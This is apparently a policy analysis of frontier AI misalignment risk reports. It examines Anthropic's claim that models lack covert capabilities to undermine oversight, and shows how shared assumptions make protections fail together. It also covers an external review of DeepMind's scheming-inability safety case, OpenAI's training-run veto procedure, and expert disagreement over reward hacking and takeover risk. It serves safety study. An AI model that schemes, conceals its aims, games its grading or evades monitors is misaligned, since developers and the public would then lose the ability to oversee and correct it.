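Covert capabilities are abilities to intentionally undermine the oversight Anthropic relies on. According to the forum post, Claim 1 is the most important because many of the other claims depend on it. Staff have not seen harmful behaviour, which is good evidence that there is little of it if models can't hide it well, but much weaker evidence if they can.

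Claim 3 shows the dependence most clearly. Anthropic gives four reasons for thinking that severe, pervasive misalignment is absent: experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers trained models to misbehave, the way it trained the current models, and its tests of their alignment. It judges that two of these reasons make such misalignment "unlikely", the other two make it "somewhat unlikely", and all four together make it "very unlikely". Separate pieces of evidence can add up in this way, but the argument from earlier models assumes Claim 1 outright, and the experiments are reassuring mainly because the misbehaviour they produced was obvious. The post's author finds the experiments a weak argument on their own but accepts the conclusion from all four together.

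The author is less satisfied with Claim 7, which is in effect that Anthropic thought carefully and found no other routes to disaster. Jackson and colleagues raise this problem of incomplete coverage for all risk models, but it is worse here because a misaligned model might find a route that its developers had not considered.

Anthropic acknowledges many of the weaknesses. It says that covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes, that models may recognise tests more often, that context-dependent misalignment may be more harmful and harder to find, and that abilities or tendencies may change suddenly as models grow. Each of these would raise the risk. The company had also not reviewed the transcripts from the UK institute's tests when it published its conclusion that harm from known misalignment was low.

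Outside checks on this part of the report were limited. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes a relatively lightweight review by METR staff, who worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and METR changed none of its own conclusions. Reviewers with this much access can find gaps in an argument, but they must take much of the underlying evidence on trust. The Risk Report also includes a review by Claude, which is hardly independent when Claude models are the subject.

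### Protections that fail together

Developers usually rely on several protections against misalignment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and further safeguards after release. The chance that all of a developer's protections fail depends on whether they could fail for the same reason.

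Suppose a catastrophe requires three protections to fail, and each fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If a single cause disables all three together, the chance is 10%. It cannot be higher, because all three cannot fail more often than any one of them does.

If the protections share an assumption such as Claim 1, the result falls between these extremes. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has strong covert capabilities, and that each protection then fails 80% of the time. If each protection fails 10% of the time overall, it must fail about 6.3% of the time when the model lacks those capabilities. Assume also that the failures are independent within each case.

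| | Chance of the case | Chance that all three fail in that case | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong covert capabilities | 5% | 51% | 2.56% |
| No strong covert capabilities | 95% | 0.025% | 0.02% |
| Total | | | About 2.6% |

The total is 26 times the figure for independent failures, although each protection is as reliable as before. About 99% of it comes from the case in which the shared assumption is false. A developer would therefore gain almost nothing from improving how the protections perform when the assumption holds, but would roughly halve the risk by gathering enough evidence to reduce the probability that the assumption is false from 5% to 2.5%.

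A developer that publishes only the failure rate of each protection leaves out the most important number, which is the chance that they all fail together. A useful estimate would also state which assumptions the protections share, and how well each would work if those assumptions were wrong. Anthropic partly does this in its separate claim about unknown pervasive misalignment, where it rates its safeguards as only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe, compared with "likely" in the other cases.

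### Turning the words into numbers

A regulator would have to decide what probabilities Anthropic's words refer to before comparing its claims with a numerical limit. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "very unlikely" for any probability up to 10%, but in ordinary speech the phrase might mean one in a thousand.

The two readings lead to very different answers for unknown pervasive misalignment. For simplicity, assume that such misalignment would cause a catastrophe unless safeguards prevented it.

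| | Lenient reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the misalignment ("very unlikely") | 0.1% | 10% |
| Chance that safeguards fail ("somewhat likely" to work) | 30% | 40% |
| Chance of catastrophe | 0.03% | 4% |

If the limit were 0.1%, Anthropic would be well within it on the lenient reading and 40 times over it on the strict one. Both readings are consistent with what the company wrote.

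Adding up the parts of Anthropic's estimate creates another problem. The total includes three kinds of natural misalignment, routes outside the eight pathways, and deliberate engineering. If "low" meant up to 0.1% for each of these five parts, the total could reach 0.5%, so it might not be low even if each part is. The estimate has no obvious reference period, because it covers harm from a particular set of models, whereas a risk threshold would probably apply to a year. It also bounds expected harm instead of the probability of a catastrophe above some size.

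For the same reason, changes in the overall risk rating are hard to interpret. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) rated the risk from models then in use as very low but not fully negligible. For Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic kept "very low" but added that the risk was higher than before. In its account of Mythos 5, it then wrote that its assessment "remains that risk is low", as if the two ratings were interchangeable. By August, the company was treating them as distinct.

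Anthropic attributes the higher August rating to greater uncertainty. Its best guess may have risen, or it may have stayed the same while worse possibilities became more credible. The difference would matter to a regulator, because whether an estimate meets a limit can depend on whether the limit applies to its median, mean or upper end. With a median of 0.01%, for example, raising the 95th percentile from 0.1% to 1% would increase the mean from about 0.03% to about 0.4%, if the estimate were roughly lognormal. The median would still meet a 0.1% limit, but the mean no longer would.

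A regulator can therefore learn from the Risk Report what Anthropic believes and why, but not whether the company is within a numerical limit. Anthropic could partly fix this with little effort by giving a numerical range for each word it uses to describe risk, even a range spanning a factor of ten. Readers could then multiply and add the estimates and see which contributed most to the total.

### An outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

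Google DeepMind took a narrower approach, with a safety case for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk, so a developer needs some idea of acceptable risk before it can finish a safety case.

Google argued that the model could not cause severe harm through scheming, the covert pursuit of aims that conflict with its developer's. It reasoned that a model would need to understand its own situation and conceal its actions as well as the most skilled humans could to cause such harm. Google's tests suggested that the model lacked at least one of these abilities. With this argument, Google did not have to prove that the model's aims are good, which would be harder.

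Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues assessed the argument with methods from other safety-critical industries in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, an April 2026 preprint. One of the paper's seven authors works at SaferAI, and the other six belong to a taskforce at the non-profit Arcadia Impact. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the project for three months, with little involvement from Google.

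The reviewers praised the clarity of the case and Google's decision to publish it, but found that it never defined "severe harm". Google DeepMind had written elsewhere that deciding whether a harm is severe is "the purview of society". The reviewers replied that, until society agrees, the developer must make clear what scale of harm it means. To proceed, they defined severe harm as a single incident with losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. Google had also published no quantified risk estimate with the case, and the reviewers could not tell whether the company had used the case to decide on deployment.

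The reviewers mainly object to Google's premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. Google inferred from this that a model would need to be exceptionally good at concealment to cause such harm. The reviewers cite two counterexamples, both accidents that involved no concealment. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million.

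Knight Capital's loss is too small to count under the reviewers' own definition, but the CrowdStrike outage refutes the premise as Google worded it. Google could reply that it meant deliberate harm, which colleagues are more likely to notice. The argument would then not cover the chance that a model causes a disaster by mistake, which an overall risk threshold would have to include.

The reviewers also ask how long such a case remains valid. Developers want their models to understand their situation better because this makes them more useful, so Google is working to create one of the abilities that its models must lack for the case to hold. Barrett and colleagues recommend that a safety case specify what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

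### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documents at an earlier stage, before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. The company describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody has dealt with before.

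A news report by Bu Shuqing (卜淑情), *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the procedure. After the training team has written its safety case, a member of another team looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent that includes an independent view of the risk. The training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if staff do not acknowledge a priority safety alert in time, and OpenAI must be ready to pause all related runs if a new problem undermines the case. OpenAI also promises to publish the findings of investigations into serious incidents.

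These rules address two of the special difficulties of misalignment, because they apply during training and the automatic pause does not require anyone to estimate a probability first. The individual vetoes also let one doubtful reviewer stop a run, which suits a harm that may be irreversible. But none of the steps Bu describes sets a maximum level of risk. Two reviewers could agree that a run had a 1% chance of ending in loss of control and still vote differently, and no one could tell from the procedure which of them had applied the company's standard.

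### Whether a limit is usable when experts disagree

Even if a limit were perfectly clear, people would still disagree widely about how large the risk is. One expert panel put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%. Forbes Australia reported that in November 2026 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that he saw a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years. He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to exploit the grading.

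The two statements concern different events, since a catastrophe need not involve a takeover. Christiano also gave no number for "high risk". But the gap is large on almost any reading. Spread over four years, 0.3% is about 0.075% a year. If "high risk" meant only 10% over three years, it would be about 3.5% a year, more than 40 times as much.

Sceptics can reasonably conclude that a threshold is unusable in these conditions. Under a worldwide limit of 0.1% a year, development could continue on the panel's estimate but not on Christiano's, so the outcome would depend on whom one asked. The disagreement is unlikely to shrink in time to help, because a few years without a catastrophe would be consistent with both views, and only the catastrophe that the limit is meant to prevent would settle the question. A developer might do better to publish its reasoning and act on specific warning signs.

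*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes another way to avoid the problem. Developers would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and would show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one. One measure of progress would be perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Developers can calculate it exactly, but the proposal does not specify where the limits should be. People who disagree about the chance of a takeover would presumably also disagree about where to set them.

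Supporters of risk thresholds can answer that the panel and Christiano might both accept a limit of 0.1% a year, even though they disagree about the size of the risk. A stated limit also shows how much the disagreement matters. Someone who thinks the panel is probably right, but gives Christiano's view a 1% chance of being correct, would estimate an average risk of about 0.11% a year and should consider the limit breached. If the limit were 1% a year, the same person would have to give his view more than a 27% chance to reach that conclusion.

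The second position is more convincing for setting a standard of evidence than for deciding whether a model passes. Developers cannot currently prove that their misalignment risk is below 0.1% a year, but they can work backwards from that limit to calculate how confident they would have to be in a central assumption. The table shows this calculation for Anthropic's Claim 1, counting only the risk that arises if the claim is false.

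| Yearly chance of catastrophe if models do have strong covert capabilities | Highest acceptable chance that they have them, under a 0.1% limit |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 500 |
| 10% | 1 in 100 |
| 1% | 1 in 10 |

Anthropic describes that chance as "unlikely". This could plausibly satisfy the last row, only if the company can also show that its other protections would hold the yearly risk to 1% if its most important assumption failed.
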